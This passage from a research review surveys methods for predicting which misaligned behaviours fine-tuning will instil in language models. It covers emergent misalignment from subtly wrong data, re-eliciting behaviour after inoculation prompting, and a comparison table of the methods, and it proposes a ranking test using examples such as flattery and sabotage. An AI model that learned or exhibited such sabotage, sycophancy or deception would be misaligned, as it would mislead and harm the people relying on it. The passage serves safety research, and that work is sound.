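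However, surprise can't be the whole explanation. Absurdly wrong answers should surprise a model more than subtly wrong ones, but in the OpenAI experiments described earlier, subtle errors led to slightly more misalignment. The effect may depend on how much evidence the data give against the model having its usual character, which its loss on the data doesn't directly measure. Subtle errors may give more of this evidence because they look more like attempts to deceive, whereas an absurd answer could be a joke.

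After inoculation, Tan and colleagues could also still elicit the behaviour with other system prompts, including some that never appeared in training. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that a prompt is more likely to do this if it puts the model in an internal state similar to the one it had during training. This similarity was a better predictor than similarity in wording or meaning. The finding closely resembles Li and colleagues' result on distance, but the evidence is correlational and covers only two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

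Like persona vectors and limited-parameter fine-tuning, inoculation is weak as a safeguard because developers have to know which behaviour to name. Betley and colleagues expect that to be difficult for generalisations like the ones they found.

### How the methods compare

The scores for these methods measure different things, so a correlation of 0.73 in one row of the table below doesn't mean that method is better than one with 0.71 in another. The access each method needs and the ways it fails are easier to compare.

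| Method | Access and data needed | What it predicts | Strongest test so far | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited-parameter fine-tuning | Control over which weights change, examples of the behaviour | Whether a model already has a behaviour | Five models crossed with five habits | Missed laziness at 5% |
| Distance from the training data | Activations | Which prompts will turn harmful | 12 combinations of model and dataset | Could not predict the effect of paraphrasing |
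| Fitted model of prompt activations | Activations, scores after fine-tuning | Scores on further prompts | Prompts left out of the fitting | Needs the fine-tuned model first |
| First gradient step | Gradients, pairs of good and bad answers | Which prompts will move | 75 groups of prompts in one model | Rated harmless chat above insecure code |
| Persona vectors | Activations, a list of traits | Which datasets teach a trait | Two versions of the same false claims | Only sycophancy was consistent |
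| Examples in the prompt | Ordinary use of the model | Side effects on other traits | 24 traits in two models | Nearly useless in the chat model |
| Forecaster that reads the data | The dataset, the model's answers before training | Which datasets cause which failures | New models and new datasets together | Unclear benefit in open conversation |
| Self-prediction | Ordinary use of the model | The model's own changes | Two large comparisons | Worse than guessing in one of them |

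Outside auditors often have only ordinary access to a commercial model, so they can use only the last three methods. The forecaster is the best of those, but it needs the fine-tuning data, which companies may not share. Developers can use all the methods, and their cheapest reliable option may be to fine-tune a smaller model on the same data and test how it behaves.

### A decisive test

None of this work ranks many unsafe behaviours by how much training they will need and then checks the ranking. Hunter and colleagues come closest, with 24 traits and models from two families. But they measured the side effects of a fixed amount of training, and ran each combination only once.

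A better test would start with perhaps 40 behaviours, most of them unsafe and some harmless, in models from at least four families. Some of the models should have public pretraining data, so that researchers can use it to rank the behaviours. Each team would publish its ranking for every model before any fine-tuning began. An independent group would then write several sets of demonstrations for each behaviour, matched for length and quality.

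The test would measure how many examples each behaviour needs, using the doubling series described earlier, and would repeat the measurements to show how much the number varies by chance. Some of the prompts should resemble the training data, because misalignment can appear only in such contexts. Forty behaviours would be enough to distinguish a moderately good predicted ranking from a random one, whose correlation with the measured ranking would typically be within about 0.16 of zero.

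A high correlation would still not be enough. Some behaviours are easy for any model, and a ranking could succeed by listing those first. Researchers could separate this from a model's own history by counting the training needed in doublings and splitting it up:

doublings = overall average + effect of the model + effect of the behaviour + remainder

Suppose model A needs 8 examples to learn flattery and 64 to learn sabotage, while model B needs 32 for each. These counts equal 3 and 6 doublings for A, and 5 and 5 for B. The overall average is 4.75. Model A averages 4.5, which is 0.25 below it, and flattery averages 4, which is 0.75 below it. Together these predict 3.75 doublings for flattery in model A, but A needed only 3. The remainder of −0.75 means A needed about 40% fewer examples than we would expect from how easy flattery is to learn and how quickly A learns in general.

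Predicting these remainders would correspond to predicting the crossover in Garcia and Koelling's table. The baseline to beat is the average number of examples that the other models needed for the same behaviour, because Hunter and colleagues' results suggest that other models are a strong guide. If a ranking based on pretraining data predicted the remainders better than this baseline, that would be good evidence that differences in pretraining data prepare models to learn different behaviours.

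Researchers could then change the history directly by giving copies of one model different documents before fine-tuning, as Hahm and colleagues did. They could predict which behaviours would need fewer examples in each copy. If the numbers changed as predicted, the result would be much like the one from the fruit flies. If the ranking worked but changing the documents made no difference, the ranking would still help developers decide what to test for, but its success would need another explanation.
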